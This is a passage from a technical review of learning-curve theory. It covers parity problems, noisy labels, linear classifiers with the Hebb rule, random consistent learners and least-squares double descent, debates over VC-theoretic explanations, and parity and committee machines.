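The earlier guarantee for a network of fixed width needed about n^(k+1) examples. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) reduces this to n^(k−1), which matches the lower bound, with a variant of gradient descent that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports the conjecture that standard networks also need about n^(k−1) examples, which has been proved only under special assumptions, such as noisy gradients computed on the whole distribution. It also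 notes that with hints, the learning curve starts to fall after fewer examples. If the learner already knows one bit of a 3-bit parity, it only has to learn a 2-bit parity, which takes about n examples instead of n².

Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, give a more exact trade-off between width and data. They define a network's effective width as the number of independent directions needed to approximate all its neurons, so a thousand near-copies of one neuron count as one. In their model of training, the learner can detect a k-bit parity when effective width times the number of examples reaches about n^(k−1), up to logarithmic factors. A wide network of near-identical neurons would therefore gain little from its width.

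Gradient descent can fail on parities even when there are no poor solutions for it to get stuck in. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) represents the parity of all n bits with a network shaped like a binary tree, and proves that no spurious minimum of the relevant kind blocks descent. A downhill path exists, but from one of the starting points the paper analyses, every such path is of order at least n/2, so it is almost perfectly level at first.

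*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compares multilayer perceptrons, the plain networks used in most of the studies above, with Transformers, the design behind current language models. The hidden subset contains half of the bits, so d is close to n. Both kinds of network trained for 10,000 steps on batches of 256 examples. With more data, the perceptrons improved steadily, but the Transformers could become less accurate. In one comparison, a Transformer trained on 8,000 examples did better than one twice as wide trained on 240,000 examples for twice as many steps. The smaller one trained on each example about 320 times, and the larger one about 21 times.

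Paren attributes the drop to slow optimisation, because training accuracy was also low at the larger sizes. Giving every training set the same number of passes weakened the effect but didn't remove it. The result doesn't contradict the textbook sentence, because that sentence assumes an empirical risk minimiser and these Transformers were not empirical risk minimisers. But a learning curve for such a model shows what it achieved in the training time allowed, so a curve that stays flat well past d may only mean that the training was too short.

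Limited memory can also delay the decline. *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* (2016) proves that any algorithm for learning parities on all n bits needs either n²/25 bits of memory or exponentially many examples. That is only enough memory to store about n/25 examples. A learner with less memory would stay near chance far beyond n examples, however much computing time it had.

### Noisy labels

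In the noisy parity problem, each label is wrong with fixed probability η, independently of the others. The problem is then no longer realizable, because the best rule in the class has error η.

Gaussian elimination fails on noisy labels because it adds up many of them. A sum of s labels is correct with probability 1/2 + (1/2)(1 − 2η)^s. For n = 100, a new input is typically a sum of about 50 examples, so with η = 0.1 the predicted label is correct with probability only about 0.000007 above 1/2.

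With unlimited time, a learner can still find the parity function that disagrees with the fewest labels. This is the same task as decoding an n-bit message sent through a channel that flips each transmitted bit with probability η, so Shannon's noisy-channel theorem gives the number of examples needed. For large n, the error stays near 1/2 until m reaches about n/(1 − H(η)), where H(η) is the entropy of a single label flip in bits, and then drops to η. The drop comes at about 1.9n for η = 0.1 and about 5.3n for η = 0.25. The VC dimension is n in both cases, so noise alone delays the drop past it, even for an ideal learner.

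Finding that function efficiently is a famous open problem, and some cryptography relies on its difficulty. The best-known general method, the Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm, adds together fewer examples than Gaussian elimination does, and takes time 2^(O(n/log n)). *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) reports a conjecture that the problem stays hard even when the noise rate is of order (log n)²/n, which means about (log n)² wrong labels in every n. For hidden subsets of k bits, *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) reports that no known algorithm runs in time n^(o(k)), which would be substantially faster than trying all subsets.

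Gradient descent tolerates noise much better than Gaussian elimination because it averages over examples. Barak and colleagues found that a network with 100 hidden neurons could learn the parity of 3 bits out of 50 even when 49% of the labels were wrong. They take this as evidence that networks don't solve parities by a form of Gaussian elimination. Label noise at rate η multiplies the useful part of each gradient by 1 − 2η, here 0.02, so detecting it takes about 2,500 times as many examples.

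### Decision trees that get worse

A decision tree splits the data on one input feature at a time. The program C4.5 builds such trees greedily, always choosing the split that looks best by itself. Frey and Fisher (1999), in *Modeling decision tree performance with the power law*, set out to predict how C4.5's error falls as the training set grows. According to Loog and Viering, they also tried a synthetic data set in which the label was the parity of all the features, on which the test error rose with more examples. Frey and Fisher attribute this to the greedy search. No single bit gives any information about the parity, so C4.5 can only choose splits based on chance patterns in the training data.

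That explains why the tree learns nothing, but not why its error rises. Changing one bit of an input always changes its parity, so the most similar inputs have the opposite label. With two bits, suppose the tree has seen 00 with label 0, and 01 and 10 with label 1. If it splits on the first bit, the only example starting with 1 is 10, so it also gives label 1 to the unseen input 11, whose label is 0. With any number of bits, a tree that keeps splitting until the training examples in each leaf agree, and has seen every input except one, always gets the last one wrong. Its error on unseen inputs climbs from about 1/2 towards 1 as the training set fills up. A tree of full depth can produce any labelling of the 2^n inputs, so its class has a VC dimension of 2^n, and the error on unseen inputs rises where the textbook curve is flat.

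## Linear classifiers: an early decline, and a peak at the VC dimension

The learning curve for parity functions stays at chance until the number of examples reaches the VC dimension, because every wrong parity function has an error of exactly 1/2 and a learner can't be nearly right. Linear classifiers can have the same VC dimension, but their errors take every value between 0 and 1, so with common learning rules the curve starts to fall from the first example. With one of these rules, the curve falls, rises to a peak at the VC dimension and falls again.

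A linear classifier through the origin has a vector w of N weights, one for each input dimension. It multiplies each input value by its weight, adds the products, and gives the label + if the sum is positive and − if it is negative. The boundary between the labels is a flat surface perpendicular to w. Because the boundary must pass through the origin, the VC dimension d is N instead of the N + 1 of general linear classifiers. With the labels coded as +1 and −1, requiring the weighted sum at each of N points to equal its label gives N equations in the N weights. If the points are linearly independent, these equations have a solution whatever the labels are, so the class shatters the points. Any further point is a linear combination of these N. If each of the N points is labelled with the sign of its coefficient, every classifier that fits those labels gives the further point +, so the class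 cannot give it −.

### Both labels stay possible

With m < N examples, the class shatters the training points together with a new input, provided all the points are in general position. Either label for the new input is therefore consistent with the training data, which looks like a reason for the curve to stay at 1/2 until m reaches N.

Nothing abrupt happens at N either. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted the labellings that linear classifiers can produce on m points in general position. Horner and Kühn (1996) report in *Neural Networks* that randomly labelled points are typically separable as long as m is at most 2N. For N = 100, linear classifiers can produce almost every labelling of 150 points, exactly half of the labellings of 200, and fewer than one in a thousand of those of 250. Cover's count also gives the probability that the training examples leave a new point's label undetermined,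 if all the labellings that the class can produce on them are equally likely. For N = 100, this probability is almost 100% with 100 examples, 89% with 200 and 49% with 300.

### The Hebb rule

Physicists studied linear classifiers intensively around 1990, using a set-up in which a fixed "teacher" classifier labels the inputs and a "student" classifier tries to match it. The inputs come equally often from every direction. The two classifiers disagree on an input only if it falls between their boundaries, so the student's error is the angle between the two weight vectors divided by 180 degrees. Biehl (2021), in *The Statistical Physics of Learning Revisited*, calls these inputs a worst case in the sense that only the labels carry information about the rule, whereas real classes often form clusters with a gap between them.

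The simplest student multiplies each training input by its label, +1 or −1, and adds up the results to get w. This is the Hebb rule, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that a connection between two nerve cells strengthens when both are active together. Horner and Kühn derive its learning curve by splitting every step into two parts. Multiplying by the label always turns the input towards the teacher's side, so these parts add up. If each input value has variance 1, the average gain per example is √(2/π), or 0.80. The sideways parts point in random directions and mostly cancel, like a random walk with m steps of length √N. After m examples, w has moved about 0.80m towards the teacher and about √(mN) sideways. With the sample ratio α = m/N, the expected error for large N is

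(1/π) arctan √(π/(2α)) = (1/π) arccos √(2α/(2α + π)).

This gives an error of 0.42 at α = 0.1, 0.34 at 0.5, 0.29 at 1 and 0.23 at 2, with no special change at α = 1, where m = N. For small α the error is about 1/2 − 0.25√α, so the curve is steepest at the start. With N = 100, the first example lowers the error from 0.5 to 0.475, more than any later example does.

The Hebb rule is not an ERM, however. It can misclassify some of its training examples even though a perfect linear classifier exists, and for large α its error falls only as 0.40/√α. A defender of the textbook could object that the early decline comes from using a learner that is not an ERM.

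### A randomly chosen consistent classifier

The natural ERM for comparison picks a linear classifier at random from all those that fit the training set, with every direction of w equally likely beforehand. Physicists call this Gibbs learning. It corresponds to the learner that picked at random among the parity functions that fit its data.

Suppose that the only training example has label + and that a new input lies at an angle φ to it. Of the classifiers that fit the example, a share of 1 − φ/180° also label the new input +, whatever the number of dimensions. The new input is therefore more likely to be + if the angle is less than 90 degrees and − if it is more. In 100 dimensions, two random directions are typically about six degrees away from a right angle, so the two labels have shares of about 53% and 47%. The Hebb rule always predicts the label with the larger share, while the random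 consistent classifier predicts it only about 53% of the time. This is why the first example lowers the Hebb rule's error by 0.025 and the random classifier's by only 0.002.

With more examples, the effect comes from which classifiers fit all of them. A classifier with error ε labels a random example correctly with probability 1 − ε, so it fits m examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. For N = 100 and m = 50, classifiers with error 0.45 are about 0.3 times as common as those with error 0.5, because most directions in 100 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to the teacher. But each one is 1.1^50, or 117, times as likely to fit all 50 examples. Most of the classifiers that fit the examples therefore have error below 0.5, even though m is only half the VC dimension and either label for the next point is still consistent with the training labels.

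*Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (Ariosto, 2025) turns this argument into an approximate curve. For large N, the share of classifiers with error ε is proportional to sin(πε)^N, and the learner almost certainly ends up near the ε that maximises sin(πε)^N (1 − ε)^m. This approximation overestimates the error because it averages the number of surviving classifiers over all training sets, whereas a learner faces one particular set. It gives an error of 0.35 at α = 1, where the exact figure is 0.34, and about 1/α for large α, where the exact figure is 0.62/α.

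The exact calculation yields an equation for R, the cosine of the angle between teacher and student:

R/√(1 − R) = (α/π) · E[exp(−Rz²/2) / Φ(z√R)],

where z is a standard normal variable, E is the average over z, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The next table sets the solution beside the Hebb curve.

| m/N | Hebb rule | Random consistent classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
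| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The random consistent classifier is an ERM on a realizable problem, and its error is a third below chance level by the time m reaches the VC dimension. Fitting the training set perfectly makes it less accurate than the Hebb rule at first, but it becomes more accurate a little past two examples per dimension.

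In *Estimating Average-Case Learning Curves Using Bayesian, Statistical Physics and VC Dimension Methods*, Haussler, Kearns and colleagues give the general condition behind this. They assume the target comes from a known prior distribution over the class and the learner picks a consistent rule at random from the same prior. The learner's error on the next example is then at most half the information, in bits, that the next label is expected to provide. If both labels are equally likely, the label provides one bit and the bound is 1/2. With uniformly distributed inputs, each parity label provides a full bit until the examples become redundant, near m = n. For linear classifiers, even the second label provides slightly less than one bit. So a flat stretch requires the two labels of the next input to be equally likely, whereas shattering guarantees only that both are possible.

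Their paper also compares average and worst cases for large samples. The general bound on the random consistent rule's error, which holds for all classes and distributions, is 2d/m, compared with 0.62d/m for linear classifiers under the uniform distribution.

One ERM for linear classifiers does stay at chance until N. With fewer than N examples, some directions are perpendicular to all the training inputs, and moving the weight vector w along them changes none of the training labels. The learner finds a w that fits its examples, shrinks it almost to nothing, and adds a long vector in a random perpendicular direction. On new inputs the random part decides nearly every label, so the expected error is practically 1/2 for every m up to N − 1. At m = N, no perpendicular directions remain. This curve is flat where the random consistent classifier's declines, even though both learners use the same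 class and distribution and fit the examples perfectly.

### Least squares and the peak

A much more common learner than this contrived one also performs poorly when m is near N. It treats the labels +1 and −1 as numbers and chooses the weights that minimise the squared difference between the weighted sums and the labels. When m is less than N, infinitely many weight vectors reproduce the labels exactly, and the learner takes the shortest. This method is known as the pseudo-Fisher linear discriminant in pattern recognition and as the pseudo-inverse solution in many physics papers.

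Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, credit the discovery of this learning curve to Vallet, Cailton and Refregier, who showed in 1989, on artificial data, that the error falls, rises and falls again. In 1990 Manfred Opper and colleagues gave the first theory, proving that in certain settings with very large N the solution improves as soon as α moves away from 1 in either direction. The name "double descent" came only in 2019, when Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a similar shape in plots of error against model size for a fixed number of examples. Researchers have since also used the name for peaks in the learning curves of deep networks.

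In the teacher–student set-up, the peak arises even though no label is wrong. A label is +1 or −1, so it can't be exactly proportional to the teacher's weighted sum. It splits into a proportional part and a remainder with variance 1 − 2/π, or 0.36, that no linear function of the inputs can predict. The remainder acts like noise in least squares. While m is below N, there are enough weights to fit the remainder exactly on the training set. The harmful part of w, which does this fitting, has a squared length of about 0.36m/(N − m), which is 0.36 at m = N/2, 3.3 at 0.9N and 36 at 0.99N. The squared length of the useful part never exceeds 0.64, so close to N, w points in an almost random direction. Beyond N the equations have no exact solution, so least squares averages over the remainders, and the squared length of the harmful part shrinks like 0.36N/(m − N).

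For large N these lengths give an expected error of

(1/π) arccos √(2α(1 − α)/(π − 2α)) for α below 1, and

(1/π) arccos √(2(α − 1)/(2α + π − 4)) for α above 1.

| m/N | Minimum-norm least squares | Least squares with the best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 1.1 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
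| 5 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The error first falls to 0.33 at m = 0.62N, then rises back to chance, 1/2, at m = N. In a finite number of dimensions, the peak is rounded and somewhat below 1/2. In 100 dimensions, a learner would have a much lower error with 62 examples than with 100.

Up to m = N this learner makes no training errors, so it is an ERM on a realizable problem, yet its error rises over more than a third of the range up to the VC dimension. Its learning curve contradicts both the claim that the curve is flat below d and the claim that error keeps falling once it starts to fall. The textbook's sentence is still literally true of this learner, because its error does start decreasing once m exceeds d.

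The peak occurs at d for a reason that has little to do with learning. Both the proof that the class shatters N points and the least-squares fit to N training points rely on solving N equations in N unknowns. Matching only the signs of the labels is easier, and remains possible for typical random labels up to 2N points, so there is no reason to expect a peak at N from a learner that needs only correct signs.

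### Badly estimated eigenvalues

The peak can be explained in more detail by how far the training inputs spread in different directions. The eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix measure this spread, and least squares divides by them. With 100 dimensions and either 50 or 200 examples, the inputs spread reasonably far in every direction they cover. With 100 examples, they almost always have very little spread in some direction. A small mismatch between labels and weighted sums in that direction then becomes a very large weight.

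Šarūnas Raudys and Robert Duin worked this out for two classes with Gaussian inputs. Their approximation of the error, as Viering and Loog describe it, has three terms. Two of them fall as examples accumulate, one because the estimates of the class means improve and the other because the pseudo-inverse discards fewer dimensions. The third reflects errors in the estimated eigenvalues and rises with m while m is below N, because each additional example adds another eigenvalue to estimate. *The Peaking Phenomenon in Semi-supervised Learning* (2016) extends the analysis to learners that also receive unlabelled inputs. These inputs can make the peak worse as well as better, even though estimating a covariance matrix requires no labels.

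A different experiment by Viering and Loog produces the textbook's curve with the same learner. The data have two classes and 100 input features. The first 99 features are noise with variance 1, and the last is the label divided by 100. The error rate changes abruptly at 100 examples, which Viering and Loog classify as a phase transition rather than peaking.

For a classifier through the origin, a perfect rule has a weight of 100 on the last feature and zero on the others, which makes its weight vector very long. With fewer than 100 examples, a much shorter vector can reproduce the labels from the noise features, and the learner selects it. The expected error is still above 0.49 at 99 examples. At 100, the equations have only one solution, the perfect rule, so the error is zero.

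If we multiply the informative feature by 100, it equals the label. The set of labellings that linear classifiers can produce stays the same, so d is still 100. But the short weight vector now uses the informative feature from the beginning, and the error is about 0.37 at 10 examples and 0.16 at 50. Changing a feature's units can therefore move the start of the decline from the hundredth example to the first without changing the VC dimension.

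### Rules that avoid the peak

The usual remedy is a ridge penalty, which adds a constant λ to every eigenvalue so that the learner never divides by a number close to zero. As λ approaches zero, the result approaches the minimum-norm solution, and as λ grows without limit, the direction of w approaches that of the Hebb rule. In the teacher–student problem, the best value lies between these extremes, at λ = 0.57N if each input value has variance 1, and it removes the peak completely, as the table shows. Viering and Loog cite a proof that the best penalty always removes the peak when the inputs are equally spread in all directions. They also warn that performance is very sensitive to the choice of λ.

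Other remedies change the number of equations or unknowns. Some researchers train on a selected part of the data, some add noisy copies of the examples, and Marina Skurichina and Duin added useless random features. Each remedy moves the learner away from m = N, and experiments show that it can improve performance.

Support vector machines (SVMs) usually need no such treatment. An SVM chooses the separating boundary farthest from the nearest training points, called support vectors. Points further away don't affect the boundary, so the SVM does not have to match all the labels exactly. In Duin's experiments, the SVM's error fell steadily where the pseudo-Fisher classifier's error peaked. Analytical results for the perceptron of optimal stability, a close relative of the SVM, show the same steady fall for particular learning problems.

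The leave-one-out argument also bounds the expected error of SVMs. Removing an example that is not a support vector doesn't change the classifier, so the SVM still labels that example correctly. In N dimensions, at most N support vectors are needed to determine the boundary, so the expected error is at most N/(m + 1). This matches the one-inclusion predictor's bound of d/(m + 1). At m = N the bound is close to 1, so it doesn't rule out a peak there. The evidence against a peak comes from the calculations and experiments.

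SVMs can also peak in some settings. Viering and Loog cite work by Spigler and colleagues in which a loss function similar to the SVM's gives a peak as the number of features varies, typically where there are more examples than features. For other models, the peak can appear where m equals the number of parameters instead of the number of input dimensions, and some learners have several peaks below N. If the VC dimension caused the peak, the SVM and the least-squares learner would both show it at N, since they choose from the same class.

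### Can VC theory explain the peak after all?

Lee and Cherkassky (2022), in *VC Theoretical Explanation of Double Descent*, argue that classical VC bounds fully explain double descent and that deep-learning researchers have misread the theory. They start from a bound of Vapnik's. For a classifier without training errors, it takes the form

error ≤ (3h/m)(ln(m/h) + 1),

where h is the VC dimension. For linear classifiers they estimate h as the smaller of N and the squared length of w, plus 1. With few features, h grows as features are added. With more features than examples, the minimum-norm solution becomes shorter as features are added, so h falls again, and so does the bound.

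The same reasoning applies to learning curves. With a fixed number of features, w gets longer as m approaches N from below, so a larger training set can have a larger h. In the teacher–student problem, w does lengthen in this way.

They tested the idea on images of the handwritten digits 5 and 8, with 800 training images and 2,000 test images. They used a fixed random transformation to turn each image into a list of features, then fitted a linear classifier to those features. The test error of the least-squares classifier peaked when the number of features reached 800, and the bound followed the same shape. They also report a very accurate match when they fixed the number of features at 500 or 1,500 and varied the number of training images. For wide networks with trained features, they used the squared length of the last layer's weights as h and again found close agreement.

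These results are good evidence that the length of w is the quantity to track, but it is not the VC dimension of the class. Multiplying all the weights by a positive constant changes none of the labels, so classifiers with short weight vectors can produce every labelling that linear classifiers in general can, and d is still N however tight the limit on length. Length matters only if the weighted sums must also be at least a certain size on the points in question, which keeps the boundary away from them. Lee and Cherkassky acknowledge that their formula is widely known as the scale-sensitive or fat-shattering dimension.

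They reply to the broader complaint by insisting that the VC dimension depends on the training algorithm. That is defensible if the class contains only the rules the algorithm can return. But that class is different from the one in the textbook passage, and for most learners nobody can work out its VC dimension in advance. Lee and Cherkassky call an analytic estimate difficult or impossible for networks trained by gradient descent.

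The fit also relies on adjusted constants. Vapnik's worst-case version has 4 in place of 3 and an extra factor of 2 inside the logarithm, and Lee and Cherkassky chose their values to match several data sets. With 2,000 features, the least-squares classifier had a squared length of 3.3 and a test error of 3.7%. With h set to 3.3, the formula gives 12% with the worst-case constants, 8% with the recommended ones, and 2.7% with the value 1 that Lee and Cherkassky suggest for clean data. The last figure is below the measured error, so that version is a fitted curve and not a guarantee. The recommended version drops below 1/2 only when m is more than about 25h, so near the peak it shows only that h is large.

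They also may not meet the theorem's conditions. Their estimate of h requires all the training points to lie within a sphere of radius 1, and they scale every feature to between −1 and 1 to ensure this. But a point with N such features can be as far as √N from the origin, which is about 45 for N = 2,000.

For someone deciding how much data to collect, the largest difference between the VC dimension and the length of w is when each is known. The VC dimension of linear classifiers is known to be N before any data is collected. The length of w depends on the learning rule, the scaling of the features and the training set, so the learner has to train on m examples to find it. By then, it could measure the error on held-out data instead.

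## Parity and committee machines: the same theory, two different curves

With the usual learning rules, a linear classifier's error starts to fall from the first example. The error of a network built from several linear classifiers can stay at chance for many examples, as happens when learning parity functions. Whether it does depends on how the network combines the classifiers' outputs.

Physicists compared two such networks. Each divides its N inputs into K equal groups and feeds each group to its own perceptron, a linear classifier through the origin that outputs +1 or −1. The parity machine multiplies the K outputs, so its label is −1 when an odd number of perceptrons output −1. The committee machine takes a majority vote, with K odd to avoid ties. Both machines have N adjustable weights, all in the perceptrons, regardless of K. With K = 1, both are ordinary perceptrons.

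### How physicists calculate the curves

The set-up is the teacher–student problem from the previous section, with parity or committee machines in place of linear classifiers. The student is again chosen at random from all the machines that fit the m training examples. The calculations let N and m grow without limit while α = m/N stays fixed, so differences between training sets average out and abrupt changes in the error become sharp. Kinzel (1997), in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, stresses that transitions are this sharp only in infinitely large networks. In a finite network, the error falls steeply but smoothly.

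The typical error depends on the average logarithm of V, the volume of weight settings that fit the examples. Averaging a logarithm is hard, but averaging V^n is much easier when n is a whole number, because V^n describes n copies, or replicas, of the student trained on the same examples. The replica method finds a formula for this average at whole n, applies it to fractional n, and usually lets n shrink to zero. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, avoid the method because it swaps two limits without rigorous justification.

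The replica method also needs a guess about how similar the copies are to one another, and a wrong guess can lead to large errors. *Statistical mechanics of a multilayered neural network* (1990) estimates how many random labels a large parity machine can store. The simplest guess gives about K² per weight, while a more refined one gives log K/log 2, which matches a theoretical upper bound. For K = 1,024, these estimates are about a million labels per weight and ten labels per weight.

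### The parity machine

Opper (1994), in *Learning and Generalization in a 2-Layer Neural-Network*, used the parity machine to vary the VC dimension d independently of the number of weights. With N fixed, adding perceptrons raises d without limit. Opper found that the machine can't generalise at all until the number of examples reaches a critical value, which grows with d. Kinzel describes the learning curves for K = 1 to 4 perceptrons. With K = 1, the error falls from the start. With larger K, it stays at 1/2, although the student fits every training example, and then drops abruptly. The drop comes later with each added perceptron. *Phase transitions in the generalization behaviour of multilayer perceptrons* calls the abrupt drop the "Aha effect".

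Monasson and Zecchina, in *Weight Space Structure and Internal Representations*, explain the flat stretch by counting regions of weight space. Every setting of the weights gives K hidden outputs for each training example, and the full list of these is the setting's internal representation. Settings with the same internal representation form one region. For large K, about K^N regions matter, and each label rules out half of them. After m examples K^N/2^m remain, and this number reaches one at

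α = log K/log 2.

Below this value, the teacher's region is one of exponentially many, so the student almost certainly lies in another. Its weights have no systematic similarity to the teacher's, so its error is 1/2. Above this value, only the teacher's region is left, and the error drops to about 0.62/α. The formula keeps only the largest term for large K, so it is a rough guide for networks of ordinary size. For K = 1,024, it gives a drop from 0.5 to about 0.06 at α = 10.

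The error of 0.62/α is the ordinary perceptron's error for large samples, and it doesn't depend on K. Once the hidden outputs are settled, each perceptron learns its N/K weights from all m examples, so it has K times as many examples per weight and an error of about 0.62/(αK). The product is wrong when one of the K perceptrons is wrong, which happens about K times as often as an error in any single perceptron, so the factors of K cancel. The VC dimension thus affects when the parity machine starts to learn, but not how fast its error shrinks afterwards.

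### The committee machine

The committee's label carries information about each individual perceptron. With K = 3, a perceptron agrees with the majority on 75% of random inputs. With K = 101, it agrees on only about 54%, but each perceptron also has far fewer weights to learn. In the parity machine, a single perceptron agrees with the label on exactly half of all inputs for any K above 1.

Under the Hebb rule, each perceptron adds up its own inputs, multiplied by the network's label. In a committee machine, this sum moves towards the teacher's weights by an average of 2/(π√K) per example. After m examples, the random sideways movement is about √(mN/K). The ratio of the total movement towards the teacher to the sideways movement doesn't depend on K. It is (2/π)√α, where α = m/N. For large K, this gives an error of 0.46 at α = 0.1, 0.38 at α = 1 and 0.29 at α = 5. In a parity machine, the average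 movement towards the teacher is zero, so the error stays at 1/2 however many examples are used.

The Hebb rule is not an ERM, but Monasson and Zecchina find that a committee student chosen at random from those consistent with the data also has a smooth learning curve. When α is large but still much smaller than K, its error is about 1.25/α, twice the parity machine's. They conjecture that the error falls to 0.62/α once α reaches the order of K. The curve shows no visible change at sample sizes comparable to the committee's VC dimension, which is of order N√(log K).

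The curves differ because the two machines give the label patterns different probabilities. With a random teacher and a parity machine, all 2^m patterns of labels on the training inputs are equally likely until the transition, so the labels seen so far give no information about the next one and every learner performs at chance. With a committee machine, a small fraction of the patterns has almost all the probability. At α = 100, with K much larger still, the labels carry roughly 13 bits of information per weight, compared with 100 if all patterns were equally likely, so most new labels are predictable. As with linear classifiers, many patterns are possible but they are far from equally likely, and the VC dimension depends only on which patterns are possible.

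### The best set of points and a typical one

These calculations concern random inputs, whereas a class has VC dimension at least d if it shatters just one set of size d, however unusual. Mertens and Engel (1996), in *On the VC-dimension of neural networks with binary weights*, distinguish the VC dimension from the storage capacity, which they define as the number of random points at which the class can produce half of all labellings. This capacity can't exceed 2d when N is large. The ordinary perceptron reaches this limit, with d = N and a capacity of 2N.

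For other classes the capacity can be far below 2d, or even below d. If every weight must be +1 or −1, the class still shatters the N points that have a single coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0, because each weight can be set to the label of its point. So d = N, as for unrestricted weights, but the storage capacity is only 0.83N. If the weights must be 0 or 1, the capacity is 0.59N while d is at least N.

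Finding d is hard when the inputs, too, can only be +1 or −1. Mertens and Engel enumerated all cases up to N = 9 and found d = 3, 4, 7 and 7 for N = 3, 5, 7 and 9. For N = 31 they constructed a shattered set of 24 points. Random sets typically stop being shattered at about N/2 points, so random sampling would badly underestimate d. In the small cases, the inputs in the largest shattered sets are as close to perpendicular to one another as possible.

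The distinction matters for the claim that the parity machine starts to learn at d. For large K, Monasson and Zecchina's transition coincides with the storage capacity, N log K/log 2. The capacity is at most 2d, so d is at least half of N log K/log 2. Counting the internal representations that K perceptrons can produce on any set of points shows that d is also at most about N log K/log 2. For very large K, the transition therefore lies somewhere between d and 2d, which agrees well, but not exactly, with the textbook's sentence.

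For small K the range is wider. With three perceptrons, the replica estimate of the storage capacity is about 5N, so d is at least 2.5N, and the count gives an upper limit of 5.4N. The large-K formula would give 1.6N. The committee machine's formula is even less reliable at realistic sizes. Its predicted capacity, (16/π)N√(log K), is higher than the parity machine's until K is about 260,000, although no rule for combining the perceptrons can exceed the parity machine's upper bound.

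### Binary weights and a sudden drop to zero

The error of a perceptron with weights of +1 or −1 falls from the start, then drops abruptly to exactly zero at about 1.25 examples per input. Neither the parity machine nor the ordinary perceptron has this learning curve. Replica calculations had predicted it, and *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017) proved it, along with the result that the best achievable error falls smoothly when the weights come from a Gaussian distribution.

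Haussler and colleagues had earlier derived a rigorous bound that shows the drop. They sort the classifiers into shells by their actual error, whereas the standard argument for a finite class treats every classifier with error above a threshold as if its error equaled the threshold. Of the Q classifiers in a shell with error ε, on average Q(1 − ε)^m fit all m examples. If the sum of these averages over all shells above some error level is close to zero, it is likely that no classifier in those shells fits all the examples, and the bound holds for every ERM.

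With binary weights, each shell contains the classifiers that differ from the teacher in j of the N weights. They have error (1/π) arccos(1 − 2j/N), and there are "N choose j" of them. The next table shows this calculation for N = 100, where d is also 100.

| Weights that differ | Error | Classifiers in the shell | Still fit 100 examples | Still fit 150 | Still fit 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
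| 1 | 0.06 | 100 | 0.14 | 0.005 | 0.0002 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 7.5 × 10⁷ | 14 | 0.006 | 0.000003 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 53,000 | 0.02 | practically 0 |
| 25 | 0.33 | 2.4 × 10²³ | 600,000 | 0.0009 | practically 0 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 0.08 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

With 100 examples, most of the wrong classifiers that still fit the data have an error of around 1/3. Classifiers with an error of 1/2 were far more numerous at first, but the examples have ruled out almost all of them. So the curve is well below chance by the time m reaches d. With 200 examples, the expected number of wrong classifiers left across all the shells is about 0.0002, so any learner that fits its training set has almost certainly found the teacher exactly.

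Among the large shells, those with an error of about 0.26 empty last, because they lose members more slowly than the less accurate shells and start with far more members than the more accurate ones. For large N they empty at α = 1.448, and the bound drops from 0.26 to zero. The true transition comes a little earlier, because the method averages the number of survivors over all training sets, as the approximate curve for linear classifiers did. Exact recovery is impossible below α = 1, since m labels carry at most m bits and the teacher has N unknown bits.

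VC theory allows learning to end much later. The smallest non-zero error for N = 100 is 0.064, and the general guarantee of d/(m + 1) doesn't fall below that until about 1,570 examples. In general it takes on the order of N^(3/2) examples instead of N. The shell method is more precise, but it requires the input distribution, which a practitioner usually doesn't know. Haussler and colleagues therefore describe their theory as an account of learning curves and not yet as a tool for applications.

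They also show that the target can matter as much as the class. One class on N bits contains the rules that give label + when every bit in some chosen subset equals 1. Its VC dimension is N. The standard learner starts with all N bits in its subset and removes any bit that is 0 in an example. If the inputs are uniform and the true label is always +, each example removes about half of the remaining bits. For N = 1,000, the expected error is practically 1 after five examples, 0.39 after ten and 0.06 after thirteen, so it falls at about log₂ N examples, far below the VC dimension. If the true label is always −, the shell bound falls gradually, with no jump.

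The 2017 paper calculates that approximate message passing, a fast algorithm that refines its estimates of the weights step by step, identifies the binary teacher only above α = 1.566. Between 1.25 and 1.566 the examples determine the teacher, but the paper left open whether any efficient algorithm can find it. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) describes the problem below α = 1.25, where exponentially many weight settings fit the examples, typical ones are isolated from one another, and the teacher looks just like the rest.

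### Leaving chance level in practice

Since 2018, mathematicians and physicists have made parts of the two-layer theory more rigorous. In *The committee machine*, Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018) proved the replica formula for a fixed number of perceptrons, K, under one technical assumption. In their version every perceptron receives all N inputs, so the machine has KN weights, and its output stays the same if two perceptrons swap weights.

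In a committee machine with K = 2 and Gaussian weights, the error falls from the start, but both of the student's perceptrons learn the same function. A transition comes at 2.04 examples per input, above which each specialises on a different one of the teacher's perceptrons and the error falls quickly. With many perceptrons, the error stays on a long plateau at about 0.28 until there are 7.65 examples per weight. It then jumps down and decays as 1.25 divided by the number of examples per weight.

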